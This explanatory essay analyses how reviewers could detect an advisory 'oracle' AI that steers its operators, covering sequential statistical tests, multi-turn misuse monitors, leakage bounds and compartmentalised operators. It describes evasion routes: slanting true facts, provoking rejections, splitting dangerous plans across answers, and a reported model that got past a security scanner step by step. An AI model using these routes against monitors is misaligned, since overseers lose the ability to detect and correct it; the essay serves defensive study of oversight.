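The SPRT ends with a verdict, so it suits an oracle that has either leaned from the start or not at all. But an oracle might change after an update, or behave well until its operators trust it. If it had been even-handed for a thousand answers, a simple total would take a long time to show the change. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, avoids this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1, so a long run of even-handed answers can't offset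 later slanted ones.

With an alarm threshold of 18, CUSUM would detect a new 55/45 lean about 400 answers after it began, and an even-handed oracle would set off a false alarm about once every 3,000 answers. Raising the threshold to 100 would reduce false alarms to about one every 20,000 answers, but detection would take about 750 answers.

### Asking again in a different order

A replay tests whether the order of the questions, or what the oracle remembers, has shaped the answers. Engineers start fresh copies of the oracle, give them the same questions in a different order and compare the answers. They need to rewrite any question that refers to an earlier answer so that a fresh copy can understand it.

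In the ward example, the oracle lowered its forecast by 3% a week until it reached 544 beds. A fresh copy with no previous figure might forecast 970, which would reveal the problem. But if the operator hinted in the question at what they hoped for, and every copy lowered its forecast to 544 as a result, the replay would look consistent.

Answers also vary by chance, so engineers should run several copies in the original order too. Suppose nine of ten copies end by recommending supplier B when the questions come in the original order, but three of ten do when the order is shuffled. If order made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 2% of the time.

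One replay can easily miss occasional misbehaviour. An oracle that steers in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of behaving well in a single run, but only about a 3% chance of behaving well in all ten if the run is repeated ten times.

### Operators who never saw the answers

The remaining two tests use evidence from outside the record. The persuasion trials compared people who had talked to an AI about an issue with people who hadn't. An organisation could do the same with its operators by randomly dividing planners into two groups, showing the oracle's answers to only one, and then asking both to make the same decision. A difference between the groups' decisions could reveal steering even if nobody could explain how it worked.

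The test needs many people unless the answers have a large effect. Suppose half of the planners who don't see the answers would cancel the oxygen contract, compared with 60% of those who do. To detect that difference with the same error rates as in the slant test, the organisation would need about 420 planners in each group. If 80% of those who see the answers would cancel, about 41 in each group would be enough.

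Good advice also changes decisions, so a difference between the groups doesn't prove wrongdoing. In the courtroom example, judges would convict 60% of defendants after seeing the prosecutor's evidence and none without it. Only a third group of judges, who saw the results of a complete investigation, would show that the right figure was 30%. For the health office, the nearest equivalent to this third group would be planners who had researched the supplier independently.

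Random verification, the 2012 test in which operators check a thousand randomly chosen answers, is simpler. If the oracle were wrong with probability p, it would pass all the checks with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If a thousand checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. All twenty facts about the oxygen supplier would still pass these checks because all were true.

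### Whole histories and single messages

Researchers have compared monitors (automated reviewers) that read a whole history with ones that read a single message or session. The comparisons so far mostly concern people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that much safety testing still scores single turns.

Dividing a task seems to help such people. Isak and Dressman gave nine language models two harmful tasks, and counted an attempt as successful if the model supplied at least half of what the task required. Attempts succeeded 19% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37% when it was spread over separate sessions. At least two models were no more vulnerable to the divided versions.

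The researchers then compared Magnet with a monitor that judged each session separately, testing both on 336 user histories, some harmful and some not. About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, and 96% of the other monitor's were, so they differed mainly in how many harmful histories they caught.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors, including one that saw only the AI's current message and another that saw everything up to that point. It used 582 harmful tasks, typically made up of seven requests, and 583 harmless ones. The tasks came from a 2025 collection by Yueh-Han and colleagues, who had also built a monitor that reads a user's requests in sequence.

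*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on simulated users who each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. The paper's monitor kept only the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user and judged them together. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

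Several members of the same team later looked for attacks spread over many user accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that groups similar requests from different users. A language model then reads a group's requests together if enough of them look suspicious. The table gives the results when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1.

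| Comparison | Measure | One message or session | Several together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Harmful series caught, with at most 10% false alarms | 78% | 96% |
| Isak and Dressman | Harmful histories caught | 45% | 75% |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | AUC | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Attacks caught, with 1.5% false alarms | 55% | 66% |

In every comparison, the monitor with more history performed better, but the size of the advantage varied. In the 2025 study, it depended on the model used. The AUC of 0.86 came from a large general-purpose model, while a smaller model trained to recognise these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in more harmless prompts made both less precise. In the 2026 study, the advantage was larger when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only 10 to 1.

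False alarms can still outnumber real ones. If one series in a hundred were harmful, the whole-history monitor in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, with a 10% false-alarm rate, would flag about eleven series in every hundred. People would have to investigate all eleven to find the harmful one.

Monitors also tend to raise the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the point where the AI first committed to something harmful and the point where it completed the task. The whole-history monitor's first alarm fell between these points in only 17% of harmful series, compared with 50% for the best monitor. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. Early alarms matter less for an oracle, because a reviewer can hold the next answer while she reads the record.

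The monitors that judged the AI's actions also made mistakes when it refused the first harmful request, flagging between 28% and 48% of those conversations with most of the models tested. An oracle's record contains refusals too, so a reviewer running the assembly test should count only what the oracle supplied.

The cost depends on how a monitor uses the history. If it rereads the whole record after each of 200 answers, it reads

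1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 answers

in total, about a hundred times as many as a monitor that reads each answer once. A running inventory like Magnet's avoids this, because the program reads each session once and keeps only a row of 0s and 1s. The 2025 monitor needed one extra call to a language model for each new prompt. The 2026 monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, since it rarely had to read a group of conversations together.

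### Monitoring long sequences of actions

Companies have started to review sequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods and that repeatedly worked around restrictions during limited internal use. In one case, after a security scanner blocked it, the model got past the scanner through steps that could each have looked acceptable.

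OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, after finding that it tended to lose track of earlier ones.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

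The account gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, although OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI also says the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the recreated situations, partly because of randomness, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from the model behaving better on the second run.

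### From malicious users to a manipulative oracle

The assembly test probably carries over best to oracles, because it depends on what the answers contain and not on who wants the result. Magnet doesn't take the user's stated purpose into account, so it could flag a dangerous set of components whether a criminal had asked for them or an oracle had supplied them to an innocent operator. But an oracle much more capable than its operators might use a plan that no expert has listed.

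Monitors that look for bad intentions in the requests carry over much less well. The operator at the health office has no bad intentions, so her questions would not reveal the oracle's manipulation. Pramod and colleagues tested a similar case, prompt injection, in which an innocent user asks an AI for help and the AI finds a harmful instruction in an email or on a web page. The monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation had done very well against malicious users, but here it scored an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When they told it to judge the AI's actions instead, its AUC rose to 0.985, and its performance against malicious users hardly changed. A reviewer watching for a manipulative oracle should therefore judge the answers and use the questions only as background.

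Pramod and colleagues also cite Hills and colleagues (2026), whose experiment used something closer to a manipulative AI, an agent that spread a hidden task over several contributions to a computer program. Monitors given only more history failed to catch it, but one that tracked how suspicion accumulated succeeded. That suggests the office should keep a running score, as the SPRT and CUSUM do, instead of only giving a reviewer a longer document.

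None of these experiments tested steering by true answers. Their harmful series all led to something recognisable, such as a fraud or a computer break-in, and researchers could label them in advance. A series of accurate but one-sided facts about an oxygen supplier has no such endpoint, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often a reviewer would notice it. There are no comparable results for using the slant test or the comparison group with oracles.

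The attackers were also not much more capable than the monitors. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, one fairly small model wrote all the AI's messages, and they warn that good results on it don't show that a monitor could withstand a deliberate adversary.

In other ways the office has an easier job than a company with millions of users, which has to decide within moments whether to block a request. The office can rerun its oracle with the questions in a different order as often as it likes, which the company can't do with a human attacker. The oracle's record is also short enough for people to read, since 200 answers of 300 words each come to 60,000 words, about the length of a short novel.

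## Where does reviewing the sequence fail?

A reviewer can read 200 answers in a day or two, but she can't consider every combination of them. Even 100 answers contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and over 75 million sets of five. If she spent a minute on each set of five, working without a break, she would need about 143 years. A program that judged a thousand sets a second would finish the sets of five in 21 hours, but it would need about 550 years for the sets of ten. It would also raise false alarms, and if it wrongly flagged one set of five in a million, someone would have to investigate about 75 of them.

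### Too many combinations

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Adding a harmless answer to a dangerous set doesn't make the set safe, so if any five answers can produce a dangerous plan, the whole record can too. An expert who could reliably judge the whole record would need only one check to detect the danger. They could then find the five answers by removing one answer at a time and judging again, which takes about a hundred more checks.

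Reviewing the sequence is hard mainly because the reviewer has to recognise a danger without knowing what to look for. She may read all five answers that make up a dangerous plan and see nothing wrong, whereas a checklist of the plan's five parts would let her check 100 answers with only 500 comparisons.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, prove something similar for language models that might reveal a secret. If someone supplies a question that makes the model reveal it, anyone can confirm the leak quickly by running the model. Certifying that no question up to a given length would cause a leak is much harder. For models that always answer the same question in the same way, this problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

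Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses. In 30 cases, a model revealed its secret in response to at least one of 4,096 possible questions. Trying 256 of those questions at random would miss every leak in about 41% of the cases. They considered only single questions, and there are far more possible series of questions.

Some very restricted models can be certified quickly, so operators could in theory choose a simpler oracle. But certification can become hard again with only two layers that each take in the whole question. It also requires a program that can recognise a leak. If an expert has already described a dangerous plan, the number of combinations is therefore mainly a problem of time and computing power. More of either won't help reviewers catch a plan that nobody has thought of, because they still won't know what counts as dangerous.

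### Honest answers can lean too

Suppose 14 of the oracle's 20 facts about the oxygen supplier count against it. An even-handed oracle would typically give this result if 70% of all the relevant facts were unfavourable. If only half of them were, an oracle that was 7/3 times as likely to report an unfavourable fact as a favourable one would also give this result. In general,

odds in the answers = odds among all the facts × selection factor.

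Suppose unfavourable facts outnumber favourable ones 7 to 3, and an honest oracle reports both kinds at the same rate. A slanted oracle would produce the same mix of answers if the two kinds were equally common and it was 7/3 times as likely to report an unfavourable fact as a favourable one. After 200 answers, either oracle would typically have reported 140 unfavourable facts. A reviewer who has only the record can't tell which oracle produced it, however long the record is.

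The slant test avoids the problem by using questions with two equally defensible answers, but someone has to know that they are. To find out, the office could pay a researcher to establish the missing baseline by drawing facts at random from inspection reports and delivery logs. A sample of 50 would show the share of unfavourable facts to within about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within about 7.

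Swapping the names may take less work. Engineers could give files on two suppliers to the oracle, then give a fresh copy of the oracle the same files with the names exchanged. If both copies recommend the same name, they are responding to the name, not the file's contents. This test would expose favouritism towards one company, but not a preference for a type of company, such as one whose deliveries are easy to forecast. It also requires files that the oracle didn't write.

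Sometimes nobody can collect the facts without the oracle. If it predicts how an entirely new vaccine will behave, the office may have no baseline until someone tests the vaccine.

### The reviewer reads what the operator read

If the reviewer reads the twenty unfavourable facts about the supplier and reasons as the operator did, she will also become 67% sure that the supplier will fail, and the operator's decision to cancel the contract will look sensible to her.

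She does have some protection, because her job is to ask how the oracle chose its facts. She can also write down beforehand what would make her suspicious, such as five unfavourable facts in a row, and follow that rule even if the facts have convinced her.

The office could also rotate its reviewers. If four people read five facts each, each person's estimate rises from 5% to only about 12%. They could then report their counts to a fifth person, who would learn that all twenty facts were unfavourable without reading any of them. Rotation works for the slant test, which only requires counting, but it works badly for assembly, because each of the four might see only one part of a dangerous plan.

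An AI could instead summarise the record, but its summary may carry the oracle's slant. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but a guesser choosing between two words could often identify it from the setting and themes. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, but in two model families leakage reached 83–84% at 12 billion parameters and above. The test didn't include summaries or persuasion, but telling an AI to leave the oracle's slant out of a summary may not keep it out.

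An automated reviewer could read the whole record and report only a verdict. It doesn't get tired, and engineers can start a fresh copy for every check. But it may share the oracle's faults, especially if the same company trained both. Suppose it misses 10% of slanted series when its mistakes are independent of the oracle's. If both systems hold the same mistaken belief in 30% of slanted series, and the reviewer always misses those, it misses

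0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%

of them in total. An AI reviewer might also pick up a pattern from the record itself, as several models did in the hedge fund test by Menon and colleagues.

A reviewer from a different developer would probably share fewer of the oracle's faults, and a simple program that only counts would share almost none. For tests that rely on counting, operators can therefore mostly reduce the risk by paying for a more independent reviewer. The risk is harder to remove when a test requires someone to understand the oracle's whole argument, because whoever understands it may also find it convincing.

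### Control through rejected answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warn in their 2012 paper on oracle AI that a lying oracle can shape what people learn by getting them to discard answers. Suppose the operator asks twenty questions about the supplier. Ten of the true answers count against it and ten count equally in its favour, so together they would leave her estimate at 5%. The oracle answers the first ten questions truthfully and the other ten with obvious lies. The reviewer catches the lies and discards them. The operator reads only the ten true answers that count against the supplier, and her estimate rises to 25%.

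Each of the twenty answers can be accepted or rejected, so there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) possible sets of accepted answers. An oracle that can reliably provoke a rejection can choose any of these sets.

The office can easily reduce this choice by abandoning the series at the first lie. The operator then keeps only the answers that came before the lie, which leaves 21 possible outcomes. The office could also look up the missing facts elsewhere, and ten obvious lies would be a good reason to stop using the oracle. An oracle might provoke rejections less obviously by making some true answers very hard to verify. A strict reviewer would be easier to exploit this way, because she rejects anything she can't confirm.

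Database researchers have studied a related problem, in which the database is truthful but the person asking may be hostile. An auditor checks each new question against earlier answers and refuses if the combination would reveal private information. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example with four secret values:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the values can be any numbers, these equations have many solutions. But suppose each value is 1 if a particular patient has an infection and 0 if not. Then the only solution is x = y = 0 and z = w = 1, so the three answers together reveal every patient's diagnosis, although none of them does so alone.

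A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, someone asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. They then ask for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be below 5, because the sum is 15. If it were above 5, the answer wouldn't show which number was the largest, so the auditor would have allowed it. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

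Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) address this in *Denials leak information* with simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the true answer to the new question. It uses only that question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the questioner already knows. In the example, the auditor checks whether any three numbers that add up to 15 could be worked out from their largest value. Because 5, 5 and 5 could be, it refuses whatever the real numbers are. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. But the auditor also refuses when the numbers are 2, 5 and 8, even though the answer would have been harmless.

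Shmatikov points out that an auditor can also fail by ignoring earlier refusals when considering a new question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that avoids leaks through refusals when people mix questions about sums, maximums and other statistics. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also found that language models' harmless outputs can carry information about a secret even when the models correctly refuse to reveal it.

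A version of simulatable auditing would also stop the lying oracle. If the reviewer chooses which questions to allow before the oracle answers any of them, nothing the oracle writes can affect her choice. But then she can't reject an answer for being false or dangerous, which is the main reason for having a reviewer. If she bases her decision partly on earlier answers, the oracle regains some influence over which later questions she refuses.

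A reviewer who can reject answers because of their content inevitably gives the oracle some control over which answers get through. The office can keep that control small by allowing few rejections and replacing the information lost to them.

### Patterns that appear too late

An auditor who checks each of a database's answers before release can prevent breaches instead of only discovering them afterwards. The assembly test can work this way, because the reviewer can stop the last part of a plan before anyone receives it. Slant is harder to catch in time, because one more slanted answer looks much like the ones before it.

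Suppose an even-handed oracle would report as many facts for the oxygen supplier as against it. As before, each unfavourable fact multiplies the odds of failure by 1.2, and we now add that each favourable fact divides them by 1.2. The operator's estimate of the chance of failure passes 50% when unfavourable facts outnumber favourable ones by 17. The table compares how soon this typically happens with how soon a reviewer could detect the bias towards unfavourable facts, using either a fixed number of answers or Wald's sequential test.

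| Lean | Answers until the operator passes 50% | Answers for the fixed test | Average answers for Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 170 | 860 | 470 |
| 60/40 | 85 | 214 | 118 |
| 70/30 | 43 | 54 | 29 |
| 80/20 | 28 | 24 | 12 |

The figures for Wald's test are for a reviewer who has guessed the size of the lean correctly. With either test, she catches a lean of 80/20 before it changes the decision, but a lean of 60/40 usually changes the decision first. Halving the lean doubles the number of answers the oracle needs to move the operator, but it roughly quadruples the number the reviewer needs to detect the lean. A better test can help with moderate leans, but a weak enough lean will always change the decision before the reviewer can detect it.

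The office can still limit the damage by allowing fewer answers before each decision. After 60 answers, a lean of 60/40 would typically raise the operator's estimate to 32%, well below the level at which she cancels the contract. But the limit would also leave her with less information if the supplier really were about to fail.

### The price of a guarantee

Instead of looking for patterns, the office could limit how much all the answers together reveal. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, derive such a limit for people who piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless answers. Suppose someone's confidence in a dangerous conclusion is p₀ before they read the answers and p afterwards. The leakage is then

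p log₂(p / p₀).

If a person's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 2.9 bits, compared with about 0.03 bits if it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. Confidence increases ninefold in both cases, but the person ends up nearly certain only in the first.

If each answer has an expected leakage of at most ε, Glukhov and colleagues show that the expected total over k answers is at most

kε + D,

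where D measures how far the answers depend on one another. D is zero if, for example, a single true value determines all of them. It can be large if an oracle coordinates its answers, as in secret sharing.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way to enforce the limit on each answer. A program releases the answer with probability

t = min(ε / W, 1)

and otherwise sends an empty reply. Here W is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak.

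Suppose D is zero, W is 0.5 bits and the office allows a total leakage of 1 bit. If the operator asks 100 questions, ε is 0.01 and t is 0.02, so she receives about two answers. If she asks ten, ε is 0.1 and t is 0.2, and she still receives about two. Asking more questions doesn't get her more answers, because the allowance is then divided among more questions.

The office could apply this rule only to sensitive subjects, or look for a less restrictive one. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that every method that meets the limit restricts what honest users can learn. Those users can still learn a lot if what they want to know overlaps little with the dangerous knowledge, or if the answers steer a malicious user towards harmless conclusions. A limit on knowledge about explosives would therefore barely affect the health office, while a limit on knowledge about viruses could severely hamper a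 vaccine laboratory.

Like maximal leakage, the method works only if someone can name the dangerous knowledge in advance. It is also a poor defence against steering. If the office limited how strongly the answers could support the conclusion that the oxygen supplier will fail, it would weaken an honest warning too.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) estimate in *Bits Leaked per Query* that learning a protected fact takes about a thousand questions when a model shows only its answers, but a few dozen when it also shows its full reasoning. A reviewer who asks the oracle to explain its reasoning may therefore reach a limit on leaked information much sooner.

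*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) finds that a simple limit on leakage no longer holds when the safe answer depends on the question. It uses maximal leakage instead, and measures how much more an answer reveals than a safe answer to the same question would. This comparison could let through more useful answers, but the reviewer would need to know what a safe answer looks like.

*SNEAK* (2026) measured the trade-off in a game where a player sends a message to help an ally identify a secret without revealing it to an opponent. Language models' more helpful messages also tended to help the opponent. Human players were just as able to write useful messages but revealed substantially less to the opponent, so at least part of what current models leak comes from a lack of skill.

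## Does it help to divide the answers among separate operators?

The health office could limit how many answers any one person reads, instead of limiting what the answers reveal. For example, it could split the oracle's answers among three operators who each see only their own share. Each operator would then be in a separate compartment, though a compartment can also contain a group. The office has to decide who receives each answer, which operators may talk to each other and who combines their work. Someone has to combine it, because the hospitals need a single winter plan.

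### Six parts and three operators

Suppose a dangerous plan has six necessary parts, each in a different answer, and the office sends every answer to one of the three operators at random. The chance that one person gets all six parts is

3 × (1/3)⁶ = 1/243 ≈ 0.4%.

A shorter plan is more likely to reach a single operator in full. If a plan has only two parts, like the two halves of the valve recommendation, one operator gets both a third of the time.

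The 0.4% figure also assumes that the oracle can't influence who gets which part and that the operators never compare notes.

| Arrangement | Chance that all six parts come together |
|---|---|
| Random allocation, no contact between operators | 0.4% |
| Two of the three operators share notes | 9% |
| The oracle can get each part to a chosen operator 80% of the time | 26% |
| The oracle repeats each part in three answers | 34% |
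| All three operators share notes | 100% |

Two operators who share notes see two-thirds of the answers between them, so they hold all six parts with probability (2/3)⁶, or nearly 9%. The probability is the same if one operator falls ill and a colleague takes over her files.

If the office sorts questions by subject, the oracle can influence the allocation. It could present all six parts as advice about oxygen, so that the operator responsible for oxygen receives them all. If the same operator also asks any follow-up questions, the oracle could write answers that invite them. The office can prevent both by assigning each question to a random operator, but operators would often deal with subjects they know little about. If each operator has a separate copy of the oracle, random assignment also works a little like context swapping, because a copy that makes the next question easier usually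 helps a different copy.

The oracle can still repeat itself when its answers are assigned to operators at random. If it includes each part in three different answers, each of the three operators has a 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, chance of seeing any given part. The chance that at least one operator gets all six parts is then 34%.

Dividing the answers among separate operators works best against a person who wants to learn the plan. It gives much less protection when innocent operators each carry out their own part. For example, one might install a database, another might connect it to the hospitals' network, and a third might open that network to suppliers. The finished system would combine these parts even if nobody had read all the answers.

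### Need-to-know and the aggregation problem

Governments have long divided their secrets in a similar way. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three conditions for access to classified US information: an official must find the person eligible, the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they must need to know the information. Even trustworthy people therefore don't get access unless their work requires it. The order also lets officials classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none reveals alone.

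Database researchers call this the aggregation problem. The US National Computer Security Center described two versions of it in a 1996 report. In one, the secret is a link between different kinds of data, such as an employee's name and salary. Compartments work well here because one operator can have the names and another the salaries. In the other, the secret depends on how much data someone has. For example, knowing that one circuit in a network has failed is harmless, but a list of every failed circuit could show an attacker that the network temporarily depends on a single connection.

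The same report covers the related inference problem, in which people use information they are allowed to see to work out information they aren't. They may also use common knowledge or facts from outside the database, so restricting access to it isn't always enough.

It is hard to decide how much information is too much. *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993) collects papers from a 1991 workshop where one researcher described the rules for some US Army systems, under which more than five records together were secret but a smaller number were not. Some participants objected that the real secret was what someone could infer from the records, not the set of records itself. A limit of seven answers for each operator would be just as arbitrary if nobody knew what an eighth might reveal.

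Motro, Marks and Jajodia argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (1994) that designers should identify specific secrets and limit how much of each one they disclose. As NCSC describes their method, the database tracks exactly which entries each user has seen and refuses requests that would exceed the limit.

Tracking each user separately fails if users cooperate, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. *Secure Databases* (1979) calls the facts a user has learned KNOWN and the facts they must not learn UNKNOWN. Security fails when the two sets overlap. If the three operators might talk to each other, the office has to combine their KNOWN sets and add everything they could infer from the combination.

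### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule under which people's access depends on what they have already seen. It applies to financial analysts whose clients compete with each other. A new analyst can read any oil company's files, but once she has read Oil Company A's, she can't read Oil Company B's. She can still read a bank's files, because the bank doesn't compete with either company.

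To use this rule against assembly, the health office would treat the six parts of a plan as six competitors. Each operator could see only one part, so the office would need at least six operators, and it might need more if they could choose which answers to read. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car company but have all chosen to read about Oil Company A, which leaves nobody who may read about Oil Company B. The office could use a looser rule that refuses an operator only the sixth part, but under either rule someone first has to recognise the six answers as parts of a plan.

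Information can also cross the wall through a file that people on both sides can read. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and a bank, while another can read about Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's file, the second can read it. Brewer and Nash therefore bar people from writing in one company's file if they can read another company's confidential data.

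An oracle that remembers its conversations with every operator could pass one operator's information to another in an ordinary answer, so each compartment needs its own copy of the oracle with a separate memory. Operators can also learn from each other's decisions. If one sees 200 new beds in the medical wards, she can guess the forecast her colleague received.

### Seven answers instead of twenty

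Twenty one-sided facts raised one operator's estimate that the oxygen supplier would fail from 5% to 67%. If the office divides these facts among three operators, two of them receive seven and the third receives six. For an operator with seven facts, the odds become

(5/95) × 1.2⁷ ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 16%. The operator with six facts reaches 14%. All three stay well below 50%, the level at which they would cancel the contract.

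The result depends on how the office combines the operators' work. If the operators vote, they keep the contract by three votes to none. If a coordinator averages their estimates, she gets 15%. But if they share their evidence, they all reach 67%.

The coordinator can reproduce the full shift without reading any of the facts. The operators' evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.6, 3.6 and 3.0. If she treats these as independent reports and multiplies them, the combined factor is about 38, which also gives 67%. She could therefore remove the protection by accident while following good statistical practice.

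Averaging protects the office from a slanted oracle but makes an honest one less useful. If the twenty facts were a fair sample of independent evidence, 67% would be the correct estimate, and the office would keep a supplier that would probably fail. Dividing the answers weakens any case built from many small facts, whether or not the case is sound. It gives little protection against one very strong fact. And if only one operator has the authority to cancel contracts, the oracle needs to persuade only her.

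### Advice that only one side receives

In October 2026, Mattsson and colleagues proved a result about advice that doesn't depend on who receives it. They consider a defender and an attacker in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both have limited computing power, but the attacker can solve every problem that the defender can. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. The theorem shows that these three conditions can't all hold:

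- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his best strategy.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

Finding a best strategy from scratch can be hard. But someone who knows one player's best strategy can find the other's by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier. If public advice lets the defender find her strategy, the attacker can find it too and then calculate his own.

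The conflict disappears if the AI can advise only the defender. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate the value of private advice with two players who each search one of two places for treasure and split it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, her average share rises to three-quarters. If it tells both players, each gets half.

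Restricting who reads an answer can therefore work in some cases where careful wording doesn't, which is a reason to screen an oracle's users. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a voluntary US system in which AI developers work with the government to select "trusted partners" for early access to advanced models. But screening can fail. Mattsson and colleagues warn that an attacker could cooperate for several rounds to obtain valuable advice later.

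The theorem doesn't show that three honest operators are safer if each reads only a third of the answers. The model assumes the AI's goal is to help the defender, whereas the health office worries that the oracle itself may be steering its operators. The model also covers only a single exchange, not a series.

The theorem rules out only perfect help. In the paper's example of well-timed silence, public advice still favoured the defender. Private advice can also backfire when the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In another of the paper's games, the defender scores 3 without an AI but only 2 when an AI privately tells her the true situation, because the attacker expects her to be well informed and changes his move.

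### A secret kept and a spy missed

British codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War shows how well compartments can protect a secret. Thousands of people worked there, and most knew little beyond their own section's task. Germany never discovered how many of its messages Britain could read, and the British public learned about the work only in the 1970s. Strict legal duties of secrecy also helped. Neither measure stopped John Cairncross, who worked there, from passing decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

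The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow for nearly nine years, shows how secrecy can also hide a pattern. His betrayals led to the deaths of at least ten intelligence sources and compromised more than 100 operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. When the CIA eventually asked the FBI for help, it didn't give the FBI enough information or access to do the job (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

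Compartments were only part of the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Who Is Minding the Spyhouse?* (1994) describes growing evidence that the CIA had and ignored, including that Ames was often drunk at work and failed to file required reports. Pooling the evidence would have helped only if someone had been willing to act on it.

### Who would notice?

Dividing the answers among separate operators weakens the oracle's influence on each of them, but it also makes steering harder to detect because no operator sees the whole pattern.

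If the oracle makes 60% of its free choices in favour of one supplier, a reviewer can reliably detect the slant from 214 choices. An operator who sees only a third of them, about 71, would detect it only about half the time at the same risk of a false alarm. A stronger slant can still be obvious to a single operator. For example, if an even-handed oracle were equally likely to report good or bad news about the oxygen supplier, the first seven facts an operator saw would all be bad less than 1% of the time.

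Whether separate operators can recognize a dangerous plan depends on whether someone has listed its parts in advance. When six parts go to three operators at random, at least one operator receives three or more of them 88% of the time. A checklist that raises an alarm at half the parts would therefore often work without the operators sharing their answers. But if nobody has made such a list, someone has to read the parts together and ask what they could do in combination. An operator who has seen only the answers about the database and its network settings may have no reason to ask who can log in.

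### One auditor who sees everything

The office could appoint an auditor who reads the record from every compartment but can't question the oracle, advise the operators or make any decisions. US special access programs, which are unusually restricted compartments for classified information, offer a partial precedent. Obama's order gives the director of a separate oversight office access to them, and an agency head can exclude the rest of that office from the most sensitive programs. But the director's job is to oversee the secrecy rules, not to look for patterns across programs.

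Dividing the answers would give the auditor more time to detect steering. In the oxygen example, a lean of 60/40 typically moves a lone operator past 50% after 85 answers, before the auditor can finish the 214-answer test. If three isolated operators each receive a third of the answers, they typically pass 50% only after about 255 answers in total, so the auditor can finish the test first. With a lean of 55/45, they would pass 50% after about 510 answers, which is before the 860-answer test would finish but slightly after Wald's sequential test would finish on average.

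If the auditor reports her findings in detail, her warning could carry the oracle's facts from one compartment to another. She could instead tell a manager only "continue" or "stop", and the manager could pause the series without reading the answers. This would keep the compartments separate, but the manager would have to trust an unexplained warning.

The auditor might also fail to give a warning. Like any reviewer, she might find the oracle's case convincing. NCSC doubted that administrators would have the time or ability to spot subtle attempts to collect sensitive data, and noted that a determined person could avoid detection by collecting it slowly. An oracle could likewise spread a plan over months, so the auditor would need to keep a running list of the parts it had supplied.

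An auditor who reads everything also holds every part of any dangerous plan. Suppose one person in 100 would misuse such a plan. With three isolated operators and random allocation, the chance that all six parts reach the same operator and that he would misuse them is 1/243 of 1/100, or about 1 in 24,000. Adding an auditor raises it to about 1 in 100, unless the office vets her much more carefully than the operators. Vetting isn't completely reliable, since Ames had once been in charge of Soviet counterintelligence in his division. The office could choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to carry out a dangerous plan, but she would also be less likely to recognise one.

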